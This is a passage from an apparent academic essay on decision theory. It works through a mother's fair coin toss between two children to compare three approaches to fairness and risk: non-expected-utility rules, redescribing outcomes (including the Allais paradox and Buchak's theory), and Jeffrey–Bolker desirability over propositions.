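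U is Fehr and Schmidt's function, which subtracts α for each unit someone else is ahead and β for each unit someone else is behind. The weight δ runs from 0, for a person who cares only about equal results, to 1, for one who cares only about equal chances. Under Saito's central axiom, dominance, a lottery that is at least as good as another by both standards is at least as good overall. He also keeps a small part of independence, requiring that mixing each of two lotteries with an outcome in which everyone gets the same amount never reverses their order.

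We can infer the three parameters from a person's choices. To find α, we ask her what equal loss for everyone would be as bad as having nothing while someone else has 1. Suppose she says 0.8. Asking the same question with the other person at −1 gives β, say 0.6. We then offer a coin toss in which the other person gets 1 or −1 and she gets nothing. If this is as bad for her as an equal loss of 0.35 for everyone, δ = 1 − (2 × 0.35)/(0.8 + 0.6) = 0.5. Now suppose a person with these values of α and β can divide the chances of winning a prize. By Saito's formula, she will share them equally only if δ is at least about 0.86. Otherwise she will keep the whole chance.

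Li, Rohde and Wakker (2026), in *The Deceptive Beauty of Monotonicity, and the Million-Dollar Question*, explain why theorists keep running into this conflict. They put a lottery in a table with a row for each way the coin can fall and a column for each person. They then consider two principles that seem harmless. Replacing a row with a better row makes the whole table better, and so does replacing a column with a better column. Together with transitivity, completeness, continuity and a preference for more in every cell, these principles make the value of the table a sum of separate values for its cells, so neither kind of fairness can affect it.

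Anyone who cares about fairness must therefore give up at least one of the two principles, not just the stronger independence axiom. Diamond gives up the principle about rows. On his view, replacing "Ben gets it" on tails with the equally good "Abbie gets it" makes the whole worse, because it turns the coin toss into a direct gift to Abbie. Broome gives up the principle about columns, and a mixed rule like Saito's violates both.

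Li and colleagues think that, other things equal, Broome's choice is more plausible, because people can interact and mutually exclusive events can't. They admit that this ranking is informal. Their argument is also weak against someone who values a fair chance for its own sake, since she thinks mutually exclusive events can be relevant to each other.

### Why not toss again?

Suppose the mother tosses the coin and Abbie wins. The mother still has the treat and the coin, and her options look the same as before. If tossing was better than giving the treat directly the first time, it should be better now, and again after the next toss. She would keep tossing and never give anyone the treat.

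If an impartial mother values each direct gift at 9 and the fairness bonus stays the same, then after the coin falls for Abbie, giving her the treat seems to be worth 9 and another toss 11. The mother is dynamically inconsistent, which means she no longer wants to carry out the plan she chose at the start.

The economist Peter Hammond turned this problem into an argument for expected utility. It relies on the principle that a choice should depend only on what can still happen, which economists call consequentialism. In *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences and Dynamic Choice*, Gul and Lantto (1990) state his result that someone who carries out her plans, satisfies consequentialism and has a continuous ranking that favours better chances of better prizes must maximise expected utility. So the mother has to give up either carrying out her plans or consequentialism.

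Machina rejects consequentialism. In the passage that Gul and Lantto quote, he argues that a person who violates independence regards a risk she bore as consumed, not as irrelevant. Ben's chance therefore still counts after he has lost, and the mother should judge each option by the whole lottery, including the toss he lost. She gives the treat to Abbie, because each child then had an even chance overall, which is worth 11. Tossing again would raise Ben's overall chance to three quarters, worth 10.5, and giving him the treat would raise it to 1, worth 9.

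Epstein and Segal show that this way of updating fits their theory. After the first toss, the mother's rule is still quadratic, but with different weights. Both children started with a weight of 9. Once the coin has fallen for Abbie, the weights are 26 for Abbie and 18 for Ben, after suitably rescaling the rule. Ben's weight is lower because he has already benefited from a chance that Abbie's win ruled out.

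The past can also affect choices about other goods. In one of their examples, two people toss a coin for an indivisible unit of health and plan to take one unit of money each. Health is worth 10 to the winner, one unit of money is worth 2 and two units are worth 3, and society maximises the product of their utilities. If society started afresh after the toss, it would give the loser all the money, since 10 × 3 is more than 12 × 2. But before the toss, that plan would have given each person an expected utility of 6.5, compared with 7 under the equal split, so a society that takes the toss into account keeps to the equal split.

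Bradley and Stefánsson test the reply on a harder case. A decision maker can give a good to one person, or pay a small cost and toss a coin between two others. She prefers the toss. But once the coin has landed, she could save the cost by giving the good to the first person, and a sophisticated planner would foresee this and never toss. They answer that if a chance is valuable in itself, the two people benefit from it however the coin lands, and ignoring the result would take that benefit away. She can foresee that she will want to abide by the result, so she can safely plan to toss. With plain outcomes, this requires her to violate consequentialism, because a past benefit affects what she does now.

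They also say that a second toss would be unfair because it would give one person an overall chance of three quarters and the other a quarter. This argument works for an impartial mother, but not for the one who favours Ben. She values an overall chance of three quarters for Ben at 11, the same as an even chance, so after Abbie wins she has no reason to avoid a second toss. Machina's reply ensures that she can keep to her best plan, but not that this plan is a single fair toss.

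Gul and Lantto propose a weaker form of consequentialism that also rules out the mother's preference. Under their principle, the lottery she chose at the start remains acceptable if it is still available and no new options have appeared, so she could toss again. They prove that, for anyone who keeps to her plans and has a ranking of the kind Hammond's result requires, this principle is equivalent to betweenness, the condition that a mixture of two equally good lotteries is as good as either. The impartial mother violates betweenness by preferring the toss. In a footnote, however, they say that her case depends on fairness with indivisible prizes and may be less relevant to a theory of rational behaviour under uncertainty. This does not show that she is irrational. *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) gives a general reason to doubt that arguments about sequences of choices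 could show it, because such arguments fail if people value prospects in their own right and not just for the outcomes they may lead to.

Harsanyi had a different objection. If past chances count, he questioned why the mother should toss a coin, since birth is already a lottery over advantages. Epstein and Segal reply that one fair lottery may be enough, and that their axioms don't require it to be artificial. They imagine a society that could force a randomly chosen person to swap a healthy organ for someone else's failed one, with no surgical risk or cost. A utilitarian society would be indifferent to the swap, but on their rule it makes things worse if everyone has already had a fair natural chance of health. They don't say which past lotteries count or what people's initial weights were. This leaves a gap, because whether the mother should toss the coin can depend on these details.

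Fleurbaey doubts that a toss adds anything. Suppose a device contains the name of the child who will get the treat. If an impartial mother could read the name, she would value the device the same as a direct gift, whichever child it named. Fleurbaey argues that she should therefore value it the same when she can't read the name, and that a coin is such a device because the way it is thrown determines how it lands. But inferring the value of the unread device from its value under each name relies on the principle about rows, which Diamond rejects. Fleurbaey does allow that a direct gift is worse than a toss if someone chose the winner out of favouritism.

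### Measuring utility without independence

An elicitor can correct the error in von Neumann's method if he knows the form of the mother's fairness term. Suppose he again sets a direct gift to Abbie at 0 and a direct gift to Ben at 1, and assumes a quadratic rule. Every lottery between the children is then worth

V(p) = p + kp(1−p)

for some number k. He needs one extra question to find k: what chance for Ben, short of certainty, would make a lottery exactly as good as giving him the treat? The equation p + kp(1−p) = 1 has the solution p = 1/k. The mother answers a quarter, so k is 4.

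He can now use the answer that misled him before, when she ranked halving the treat as equal to a lottery that gives Ben a 0.174 chance. By the new formula, that lottery is worth 0.174 + 4 × 0.174 × 0.826, or about 0.75, which is the correct value.

This result depends on the quadratic form. Suppose the elicitor had instead assumed a bonus proportional to the smaller of the two chances. Her answer of a quarter would then have implied a bonus of three times the smaller chance, and he would have put halving at about 0.70. He can test which form fits by asking her to compare even chances with a three-quarters chance for Ben. The quadratic rule makes the two equally good, as mixture symmetry requires, while the other rule makes even chances better.

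But no such question can distinguish V from 2 to the power V. Epstein and Segal say that their function is meaningful only for the order it gives. To read step sizes from it, the elicitor must also assume that fairness is a separate amount added to the average value of the prizes. The mother's choices fit that assumption but don't require it.

The part of independence that Saito keeps would justify the scale described earlier, built from lotteries in which both children always get the same thing, but the quadratic rule doesn't. If we extend the mother's formula to two whole treats, giving both children one is worth 10 + 8 + 8 = 26 and giving them none is worth 0. An even chance of these two outcomes is worth 11, not the midpoint, 13, because the product term also applies when the children win or lose together.

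The elicitor must also be careful about how he asks. Experimenters often ask a subject many questions and carry out her answer to one of them, picked at random. Li and colleagues show that this gives truthful answers only if the subject satisfies the principle about rows, and so treats each question as if it were the only one. They expect most subjects to satisfy it. But suppose the mother answers two questions, and a coin decides which answer counts. In the first, she chooses between giving the treat directly to Abbie and giving it directly to Ben. In the second, she chooses between giving it directly to Ben and halving it. If she answers truthfully, Ben gets the treat either way, which is worth 10. If she names Abbie in the first question and Ben in the second, she creates a fair toss worth 11, and the elicitor will wrongly conclude that she prefers Abbie.

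## The second view: write fairness into the outcome and keep expected utility

Several philosophers keep expected utility as the rule for ranking lotteries and change the description of what the mother can get. Schwarz advises in *Risk* that when someone's choices seem to violate expected utility, we should first check whether the table of outcomes leaves out something she cares about. If it does, maximising expected utility based on that table would mean ignoring that concern, which she has no reason to do. Weirich (2001) similarly argues in *Risk's place in decision rules* that expected utility can take proper account of risk if we interpret an option's possible outcomes broadly enough. John Broome and James Dreier also defend finer descriptions of outcomes, though they disagree about when to allow them.

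### The mother's table with fairness in it

Once a toss that Ben wins and a direct gift to him count as different outcomes, we can add the fairness bonus of 2 for an even toss to both of its results:

| | Heads | Tails | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the treat to Abbie | Abbie gets it as a direct gift: 8 | Abbie gets it as a direct gift: 8 | 8 |
| Give the treat to Ben | Ben gets it as a direct gift: 10 | Ben gets it as a direct gift: 10 | 10 |
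| Let the coin decide | Abbie wins it in a fair toss: 10 | Ben wins it in a fair toss: 12 | 11 |

The toss now has higher expected utility than choosing either child, and she still prefers Ben if she has to choose. For any chance p that Ben wins, his winning is worth 10 + 8p(1−p) and Abbie's winning is worth 8 + 8p(1−p). If Ben has a quarter chance, these are 11.5 and 9.5, and the lottery is worth ¼ × 11.5 + ¾ × 9.5 = 10, as before. Expected utility over these outcomes ranks every lottery between the children exactly as the curved formula V does over plain outcomes.

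The new descriptions also explain why an impartial mother, who values each direct gift at 9, doesn't toss again. Once Abbie has won, giving her the treat completes a fair toss and is worth 11, while either result of a second toss would be worth 10.5. The values are the same as in Machina's reply, but here the outcome already includes the past.

### The Allais paradox

Finer descriptions of outcomes can also accommodate the gambles Allais used against the independence axiom. Baccelli and Mongin (2021), in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, present them as draws from an urn of 100 numbered balls, with prizes in millions of French francs. A person chooses first between A and B, then between C and D.

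| | Balls 1–10 | Ball 11 | Balls 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| B | 500 | 0 | 100 |
| C | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| D | 500 | 0 | 0 |

Most people prefer A to B, because A guarantees a fortune. They also prefer D to C, because the chances of winning are nearly the same and D's prize is five times as large. Together, these preferences violate the sure-thing principle, Savage's counterpart of independence, which requires people to disregard a payment that both options share. Balls 12 to 100 pay the same under A as under B, and the same under C as under D. On the other balls, A is identical to C and B is identical to D, so anyone who prefers A to B should also prefer C to D.

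Preferring A to B means that 0.11 U(100) > 0.10 U(500) + 0.01 U(0), and preferring D to C means the reverse, so no utilities for sums of money satisfy both.

A defender of expected utility can reply that the two zeros on ball 11 are different outcomes. If the person chose B, she has nothing after turning down a certain fortune. If she chose D, she has nothing but never had a safe option. Suppose her utility is 10 for 100 million, 12 for 500 million and ordinarily 0 for winning nothing, but −20 for winning nothing after turning down a certain fortune. Then A is worth 10 and B is worth 1.2 − 0.2 + 8.9 = 9.9, while C is worth 1.1 and D 1.2, so she maximises expected utility by making both popular choices. Allais would not have welcomed this defence, since he considered the choices reasonable and rejected the expected utility rule.

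### Does the theory still rule anything out?

In both cases, we chose the numbers after seeing the choices. Baccelli and Mongin quote the decision theorist Howard Raiffa's 1968 complaint about this: "no longer is zero the same as zero". The psychologist Amos Tversky warned in 1975 that without limits on how we interpret outcomes, the theory becomes empty, both as a description of behaviour and as advice.

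We can reproduce the problem for any series of choices, however odd, by assigning utility 1 to outcomes in which the person has made those choices and 0 to all others. She then maximises expected utility. Schwarz accepts this. We can imagine someone whose only goal is to behave in exactly that way, and doing so would certainly promote her goal.

In her book *Risk and Rationality*, the philosopher Lara Buchak develops the complaint into two objections, which Schwarz reports in *Localism in decision theory*. If expected utility can fit any choices, it loses its normative force, because nobody's choices can count as mistakes. And if many different utilities and probabilities fit the same choices, we can't infer a person's beliefs and desires from her choices.

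The mother's table shows how much information is lost. Her preference for the toss depends only on the average of its two results. We used 10 and 12, but 11 and 11 or 0 and 22 would fit her choices equally well. Her choices among the three options don't reveal her beliefs about the coin either. If each result of the toss is worth 11, the toss is worth 11 whatever probability she gives to heads.

Schwarz replies that expected utility theory still has normative force because it connects choices with beliefs and desires. If the mother values the outcomes as in the table and believes the coin is fair, she makes a mistake by giving the treat directly to Ben. The only thing we can no longer do is use the theory to criticize her choice without knowing anything about her beliefs and desires, and Schwarz doesn't think we should be able to do that.

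He adds that richer outcomes can show what is wrong with some choices. A poker player who takes bad risks for the thrill need not be irrational. But many players also want to be the kind of person who makes money in the long run, and this conflicts with their desire for thrills. A theory that leaves both desires out of the outcomes can't describe the conflict.

Schwarz grants Buchak's premise about reading minds from choices, but knows of nobody who seriously thinks that choices alone determine beliefs and desires. What people perceive, for example, also bears on what they believe. If we do want to restrict desires so that choices reveal more, he sees no reason to exclude desires for fairness or integrity. It would make more sense to exclude a basic desire to own either 48,526 concert tickets or a number of dollars divisible by 217, which plain outcomes allow. This answers Buchak's argument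 for plain outcomes, but an elicitor still has to find out what the mother wants.

### When two outcomes count as different

Broome accepts redescription but wants to limit it. *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* (Mamou, 2018) discusses his example of Maurice at length. Maurice prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, visiting Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. He says that staying at home makes him look like a coward if the alternative was mountaineering, but not if it was Rome. If staying at home counts as a different outcome in each case, his preferences are no longer circular. But if people can always divide outcomes in this way, transitivity doesn't constrain anyone's preferences.

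Broome therefore proposes that we distinguish two outcomes if and only if a rational person could prefer one to the other because of how they differ. As an alternative, he considers letting people divide outcomes as finely as they like but requiring them to be indifferent where a difference gives no reason for a preference. Johan Gustafsson's principle, which Schwarz quotes alongside Broome's, treats two outcomes as the same if and only if rationality requires indifference between getting one for certain and getting the other for certain.

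The mother satisfies both principles, since the fairness of a toss is a good reason to prefer it. If she preferred a toss because it took place on a Tuesday, she probably would not satisfy both.

Schwarz rejects these limits. Suppose rationality requires indifference between x and y, but someone prefers x and would pay to get it. According to Broome and Gustafsson, her utility function must assign x and y the same value, so she violates expected utility when she pays. Schwarz thinks her desire is irrational, but that given this desire, she should pay for x. For measurement, he seems clearly right, because an elicitor who gave x and y the same number would record what she ought to want instead of what she wants.

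Dreier worries about Broome's principle because there might be a good reason for a person's preference that isn't the reason she holds it. He suggests asking Maurice whether he cares what the alternative to staying at home was. If Maurice hadn't noticed that his preferences form a circle, they are irrational, even though a theorist could redescribe the options to remove the circle. Dreier also proposes testing whether Maurice would rather stay at home, having been offered Rome, than go mountaineering. No real choice offers him exactly these two options, but a preference for staying at home would support Maurice's explanation.

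Mamou replies with the example of Mauricette, who makes the same three choices for different reasons. She prefers mountaineering to home because she loves skiing, and Rome to mountaineering because she loves the city. But she prefers home to Rome, because being in Rome makes her homesick when she could have stayed at home. Her choices make sense, yet she has no reason to prefer staying at home to mountaineering, even when the alternative to home was Rome. So a person can fail Dreier's test and still be rational.

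Baccelli and Mongin think the best available principle is to count two outcomes as different when the person herself prefers one to the other. It can be hard to check whether she does. We can ask the mother whether a toss that Ben wins is better than a direct gift to him, and she will understand the question. But someone who has just chosen A over B may not know whether her zero on ball 11 is the same as the zero in D. Even if she says she was afraid of regret, that fear could have influenced her choice in several ways.

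### Buchak's theory and Pettigrew's recasting

Buchak's own response to Allais adds an attitude to risk and leaves the descriptions of outcomes unchanged. *Risk and Tradeoffs* describes two people who would rather have $50 than a coin toss for $100 or nothing. Alice needs exactly $50 for a bus ticket and has little use for more. Bob values the second $50 as much as the first, but he wants a guarantee. Standard theory represents both as valuing each additional dollar less than the last, which is wrong about Bob.

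In her theory, a gamble that pays x₂ with probability p and the worse prize x₁ otherwise has the value

U(x₁) + r(p)[U(x₂) − U(x₁)]

where r is a function that rises from 0 to 1 and expresses how much weight the person gives to the chance of doing better than the worst prize. If r(p) = p, this is expected utility. If r(p) = p² and Bob's utilities equal the dollar amounts, the toss is worth only 25 to him. For more than two prizes, we start from the worst and add each step up, weighted by r of the probability of getting at least that much.

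This theory produces the Allais choices without redescribing the outcomes. Let winning nothing be worth 0, 100 million worth 1 and 500 million worth 2, and let r(p) = p². Then A is worth 1 and B is worth 0.99² + 0.1² = 0.9901, while C is worth 0.11² = 0.0121 and D is worth 2 × 0.1² = 0.02.

The theory still can't account for the mother's preference for the toss, however. Since r(p) always lies between 0 and 1, a gamble's value can't be higher than that of its best prize. If the outcomes leave out fairness, the toss is therefore never better than a direct gift to Ben. Buchak would have to write fairness into the outcomes or add a further attitude for it. Schwarz makes the general point in *Risk* that if utility covers only some of what people want, every other kind of desire requires a new modification of the rule.

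Thoma and Weisberg raise a different difficulty in *Risk writ large*. They argue that Buchak's theory, though motivated by small decision problems like Allais's, by its nature applies to outcomes that include everything that matters. If the Allais gambles are stated with such outcomes in one natural way, the version of the theory in her book favours risk instead of avoiding it.

Pettigrew (2015), in *Risk, rationality and expected utility theory*, argues that orthodox theory can accommodate every preference that Buchak's can. He treats a prize together with the gamble it belongs to as one outcome. Suppose a gamble offers prizes with utilities 3, 5 and 6, with probabilities 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, to a person whose risk function is r(p) = p². Buchak's formula gives 3 + 0.7² × 2 + 0.4² × 1 = 4.14. We can get the same total by multiplying the three utilities by 1.7, 1.1 and 0.4, which gives 5.1, 5.5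 and 2.4, and then taking the ordinary expected value.

Buchak had considered a similar recasting and rejected it because the multipliers were ambiguous when two prizes were equally good. If we split the middle prize into two prizes worth 5 each, with probabilities 0.2 and 0.1, the more likely one gets a new utility of 6 if we count it first and 5 if we count it second. Pettigrew solves this by grouping equally good prizes, so both get 5.5. In *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, Buchak accepts this answer but raises another objection. The zero of the original scale is arbitrary, so we should be able to subtract the same amount from all three utilities without changing anything important.

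| Original utilities | Recast worst prize | Recast middle prize | Recast best prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 5, 6 | 5.1 | 5.5 | 2.4 |
| 0, 2, 3 | 0 | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| −2, 0, 1 | −3.4 | 0 | 0.4 |

All three rows represent the same choices between gambles, but the best prize comes last in the top row and first in the bottom row. If the person does rank these finer outcomes, we can't work out the ranking from Pettigrew's numbers. Buchak concludes that the numbers combine two attitudes that her theory separates.

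This objection doesn't affect the numbers in the mother's table. We added a fairness bonus to the plain values instead of multiplying them, so raising every plain value by 5 raises every new value by 5 and leaves their order unchanged.

Pettigrew also argues that people should maximise expected utility. Suppose a bet on heads in a fair coin toss pays 100 units of utility or nothing, a bet on tails does the reverse, and not betting gives 50. A person who uses expected utility estimates the value of each option at 50. A person who uses Buchak's formula with r(p) = p² puts each bet at 25 and not betting at 50. However the coin lands, the squared errors of the estimates add up to 5000 for the first person and 6250 for the second. Buchak answers that this doesn't make anyone choose an option that is certain to turn out worse than another. It shows only that the second person's estimates are worse,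 taken together, on a measure that penalises large errors more than proportionally.

### Three complaints from decision theory

Baccelli and Mongin think the debate about when outcomes differ misses the main problems with redescription. They have three complaints.

**Logical triviality.** Redescribing the outcomes saves an axiom by making it inapplicable. Baccelli and Mongin's simplest example is Amartya Sen's polite guest, who takes the middle slice from three slices of cake but the smaller slice when offered only the two smaller ones. This violates the principle that something chosen from a larger set should still be chosen from a smaller set that contains it. If we call the middle slice "the second largest" in one case and "the largest" in the other, the smaller set is no longer part of the larger one, so the principle doesn't apply. Similarly, in the mother's case, independence no longer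 forbids her preference for the toss, but it doesn't imply it either. Baccelli and Mongin want an axiom that, together with her other preferences, would imply it.

Defenders usually add regret only to ball 11 in the Allais table, which can leave the table incomplete. Someone who chooses A and draws ball 5 has missed 500 million, and may regret that too. Whether regret explains her choices depends on how all these regrets balance. This complaint doesn't apply to the mother's table, since every entry includes how she allotted the treat.

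Defenders of this view tend to address each counterexample in isolation, without using economists' theories of politeness, regret and disappointment. Baccelli and Mongin therefore use such theories to test the regret explanation of the Allais paradox, and arrive at a dilemma.

For each ball, the minimax-regret rule compares what a gamble pays with the best payment available from either gamble. It then selects the gamble whose largest regret is smaller. If nothing, 100 million and 500 million have utilities of 0, 10 and 12, the largest regret is 2 for A and 10 for B, so the person chooses A. But the figures for C and D are also 2 and 10, so she chooses C. Any theory that compares gambles ball by ball in this way respects the sure-thing principle, and so can't produce the popular choices. (One regret theory does produce them, by assuming that separate draws settle the two gambles.)

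A theory of disappointment compares a prize with what the same gamble could have paid on other balls. In David Bell's version, disappointment grows with the shortfall from the gamble's average payment. Drawing ball 11 leaves a person 139 million short after choosing B, but only 50 million short after choosing D. Baccelli and Mongin say that a very cautious person, who looks only at the worst case, will choose A and D. This seems to be a slip. C's worst case is a shortfall of only 11 million, so she would choose C rather than D. The theory does produce the popular choices if we average over the balls and assume that a shortfall of 139 million lowers her utility by 20 units and much smaller ones barely lower it. But it violates the sure-thing principle because it compares prizes on different balls, whereas regret satisfies the principle but doesn't explain the choices.

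The second half of the dilemma holds only if the axiom is about sums of money. If "nothing, and 139 million below average" counts as an outcome, then averaging over the balls is expected utility with a value of −20 for that outcome, as in the redescription above. The axiom is then not violated, but again because it has nothing to apply to, so the dilemma reduces to the complaint about triviality.

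Baccelli and Mongin view one redescription more favorably, which addresses a puzzle by Daniel Ellsberg. An urn contains one red ball and two others that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No probabilities fit both choices, because red would have to be both more and less likely than black. Some theories explain these choices by separating uncertainty about the urn's contents from uncertainty about the draw, and applying expected utility to each, with a curved function in between. But this solution redescribes the states of the world and changes the formula, while the outcomes remain sums of money, so it gives little support to redescribing outcomes alone.

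### What each side must concede

Schwarz thinks the dispute is largely verbal. Economists define utility over goods to explain what consumers do, while philosophers want a general account of how to pursue any goals in light of information. He denies that his approach is unsystematic. Any version of expected utility has to say what an outcome is, and a list of goods is not the correct description by default. A philosopher can say, for example, that an outcome is everything that would be the case if the person chose the option.

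Schwarz therefore concedes that expected utility, as he reads it, predicts nothing by itself. To get predictions, he would keep the rule and restrict the utility function. For example, if we assume that the mother's fairness bonus always equals 8p(1−p), we can predict that she will be indifferent between giving the treat directly to Ben and giving him a quarter chance of it. Checking this prediction would test the assumption about fairness, not the rule. Schwarz also allows that for some purposes, such as modelling regret, economists may find it more convenient to keep plain outcomes and change the rule.

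Those who prefer plain outcomes must concede that their utility function leaves out some of what people want. The mother would still choose badly if she followed a rule that adds an attitude to risk, and someone who made a promise might choose badly by following a rule that adds fairness in chances. They can defend each rule as a useful model, but not as a general account of rational choice.

Defenders of redescription face another problem if they want to measure utility. Von Neumann's method can't produce the 10 and 12 in the mother's table, because some of the lotteries it needs could not exist. Weirich (2016), in *Risk as a Consequence*, argues that how broadly we should describe an option's consequences depends on whether we evaluate options using preferences alone or also use probabilities and utilities defined independently of preferences. Anyone who thinks the right numbers are 10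 and 12 rather than 11 and 11 must either define utility independently of preference or derive it from preferences between things other than lotteries.

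## The third view: compare propositions instead of lotteries

Ramsey's 1926 method measures utility without lotteries, using gambles that depend on whether some proposition is true. In the 1960s, Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker developed a theory that doesn't use gambles either. In it, a person compares pieces of news, and the news that one of two things has happened replaces a lottery between them.

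### Ramsey's gambles

Ramsey starts with a neutral proposition, one the person doesn't care about. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the example that the number of stars is even. If a woman who prefers tea to milk is indifferent between "tea if the number is even, milk if it is odd" and the reverse, her credence (degree of belief) in each case must be ½.

If milk has utility 0 and tea 1, either gamble has expected utility ½, so any drink she ranks equal to it has utility ½. A drink she ranks equal to a gamble between milk and the ½ drink has utility ¼, and repeating this step gives finer points on the scale. To measure drinks she prefers to tea, Ramsey compares two gambles. If she is indifferent between "milk if even, cocoa if odd" and "the ½ drink if even, tea if odd", both have expected utility ¾, so cocoa has utility 1.5.

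Once Ramsey knows her utilities, he can measure her other beliefs. If coffee has utility 1/5 and she ranks it equal to "tea if it rains tomorrow, milk if it doesn't", then her credence in rain is 1/5. Ramsey works out probabilities from preferences, so he doesn't have to tell people the chances as von Neumann does. His method requires eight axioms, and some are hard to defend as demands of rationality. For example, there must be a neutral proposition that she believes to degree exactly ½, and a reward worth exactly as much as the gamble on it.

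If the mother carries out the gamble "Abbie gets the treat directly if the number of stars is even, and Ben gets it directly if it is odd", the stars decide who gets the treat, so neither child gets it directly. But *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* points out that a gamble could instead be a conditional proposition. The number of stars may be even and the mother may simply have chosen Abbie, or it may be odd and she may simply have chosen Ben. Nobody needs to have counted the stars, so the proposition is consistent. Schwarz says only that Ramsey's approach might still work on this reading, and the kind of conditional we use matters.

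### The value of news

Jeffrey's theory, presented in *The Logic of Decision* (1965), treats a proposition as the set of possible worlds in which it is true. As Joyce (2000) puts it in *Why We Still Need the Logic of Decision*, a person prefers proposition A to proposition B if, all things considered, she would rather learn that A is true than that B is true.

Suppose a picnic will take place in Alder Park, Buckeye Park or Cedar Park, and you like Alder best and Cedar least. In *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, Schwarz uses this example to explain how the value of news depends on beliefs. The news that the picnic will be in Alder or Buckeye can't be better than hearing that it will be in Alder, or worse than hearing that it will be in Buckeye. If you think Buckeye very unlikely, it is almost as good as hearing that it will be in Alder. For any A and B that can't both be true, Jeffrey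 therefore takes an average weighted by their probabilities:

V(A or B) = [P(A)V(A) + P(B)V(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)]

Jeffrey calls V desirability. We divide by P(A) + P(B) because otherwise every unlikely proposition would have a desirability near zero, even though unlikely things can be very good or very bad.

Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, contrasts Jeffrey's theory with theories that combine outcomes into gambles. To form a gamble, we have to imagine a change in what causes what. For example, a person might have to compare gambles in which a coin toss determines tomorrow's weather, even though coin tosses don't affect the weather. In Jeffrey's theory, she keeps her actual beliefs about how the world works, including the probabilities she gives to propositions A and B. If either is possible, so is "A or B".

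### The treat as a piece of news

Suppose the mother has left the treat with the children's grandmother, and cares how the grandmother allots it exactly as if she were doing it herself. She thinks one of five things will happen:

| What she might hear | Probability | Desirability |
|---|---|---|
| Abbie got it directly | 0.1 | 8 |
| The children got half each | 0.4 | 9.5 |
| Ben got it directly | 0.3 | 10 |
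| Abbie won it in a fair toss | 0.1 | 10 |
| Ben won it in a fair toss | 0.1 | 12 |

No lottery can have the two direct gifts as its prizes. But the news "Abbie got it directly, or Ben did" is consistent and may well be true. Its desirability is the average of the two gifts' desirabilities, weighted by their probabilities: (0.1 × 8 + 0.3 × 10) / 0.4 = 9.5. She would therefore be just as pleased to hear that the children got half each.

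An elicitor who knows her probabilities can use this indifference to measure the utility of halving. If one child got the treat directly, she thinks it is three times as likely to have been Ben as Abbie. So if a direct gift to Abbie has utility 0 and a direct gift to Ben has utility 1, halving has utility 0.75. This is correct, whereas von Neumann's method gave 0.17.

The elicitor can measure the results of the toss in the same way. The mother is indifferent between hearing that Ben got the treat directly (worth 10 to her) and hearing that either Abbie got it directly (8) or Ben won it in a toss (12), because the average of 8 and 12 is 10. From this, the elicitor can place Ben's winning a toss at 2 on its scale, which corresponds to 12. Her choices among the three original options fitted values of 11 and 11 for the toss results as well as 10 and 12, but her preferences between pieces of news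 rule out 11 and 11, under which she would not mind which child won.

The mother's beliefs fix the probabilities, so the elicitor can't adjust them as he would with a wheel and has to adjust the propositions instead. Suppose halving were worth only 9. He could ask about the news that either Abbie got the treat directly, or Ben got it directly and a die rolled in another town landed on 1 or 2. The second possibility now has probability 0.1, the same as the first, and the news is worth 9. The die had no influence on who got the treat, so Ben's gift is still direct.

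The same arithmetic explains why the kind of conditional matters for Ramsey's gambles. Suppose the gamble on the number of stars is just the proposition that either the number is even and Abbie gets a direct gift, or the number is odd and Ben gets one. If the number of stars is independent of the gifts, these two cases have probabilities 0.05 and 0.15, and the gamble is worth 9.5. An elicitor who gives both cases equal weight, as Ramsey does, would then put halving at 0.5. The elicitor can justify equal weights only with a conditional whose value depends on the probability that the number of stars is even, not on the probability of each gift.

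### Bolker's axioms

Bolker (1966), in *Functions resembling quotients of measures*, showed which rankings of propositions have probabilities and desirabilities that fit Jeffrey's formula. The ranking must be complete, transitive and, in a certain sense, continuous. It must also satisfy two conditions on propositions that exclude each other, meaning that no two of them can be true together:

- **Averaging.** If A is better than B, then "A or B" is worse than A and better than B. If A and B are equally good, "A or B" is as good as either.
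- **Impartiality.** Suppose A and B are equally good, and C is better or worse than both. If "A or C" is as good as "B or C", then "A or D" is as good as "B or D" for every other D.

Averaging resembles the independence axiom, but Broome points out that it is much weaker, because we can't combine propositions with whatever probabilities we like. The mother's preferences satisfy averaging, since the news that a fair toss decided is the news that either Abbie or Ben won it, and its value of 11 lies between the values of those two possibilities, 10 and 12. Unlike independence, averaging allows the toss to be better than a direct gift to Ben, because the toss is not a disjunction of the direct gifts.

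Descriptions that leave out the process cause no trouble either. The news that Ben got the whole treat covers two possibilities, a direct gift and a win in a toss, so it is worth (0.3 × 10 + 0.1 × 12) / 0.4 = 10.5. If the mother came to think a toss was more likely, this value would rise, even though she would care no more about fairness than before.

The Impartiality axiom concerns a test for comparing probabilities. Suppose the mother would find it equally good news that Abbie wins a toss or that Ben gets the treat directly. We combine each proposition with a third, that Abbie gets the treat directly, and the combination with Abbie's win is worth 9 while the one with Ben's direct gift is worth 9.5. The third proposition lowers the value of Ben's direct gift less, so the mother must think that gift is more likely than Abbie's win. If the two combinations were equally good, she would have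 to think the two events equally likely. The axiom requires the test to give the same answer whichever third proposition we use.

### Measuring the probabilities too

The elicitor found the right value for halving only because he knew the probabilities 0.1 and 0.3. These probabilities are the mother's beliefs, so he has to measure them as well. If he had wrongly assumed that she thought the two direct gifts were equally likely, he would have assigned halving a value of 0.5.

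Jeffrey's formula lets us calculate a probability from desirabilities. If T is a proposition that is certain to be true, then

P(A) = [V(T) − V(not A)] / [V(A) − V(not A)]

In the example, V(T) is 9.8, the average of all five possibilities. The news that the children got half each has desirability 9.5, and the news that they did not has desirability 10, so the probability that they got half each is (9.8 − 10) / (9.5 − 10) = 0.4. But this calculation requires the desirabilities, which the elicitor was trying to find. He has to get both the probabilities and the desirabilities from the mother's ranking, which usually doesn't determine either.

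Suppose we set V(T) to 0. Bolker's uniqueness theorem says that P and V can then be replaced by

P′(A) = P(A)[cV(A) + 1]

V′(A) = aV(A) / [cV(A) + 1]

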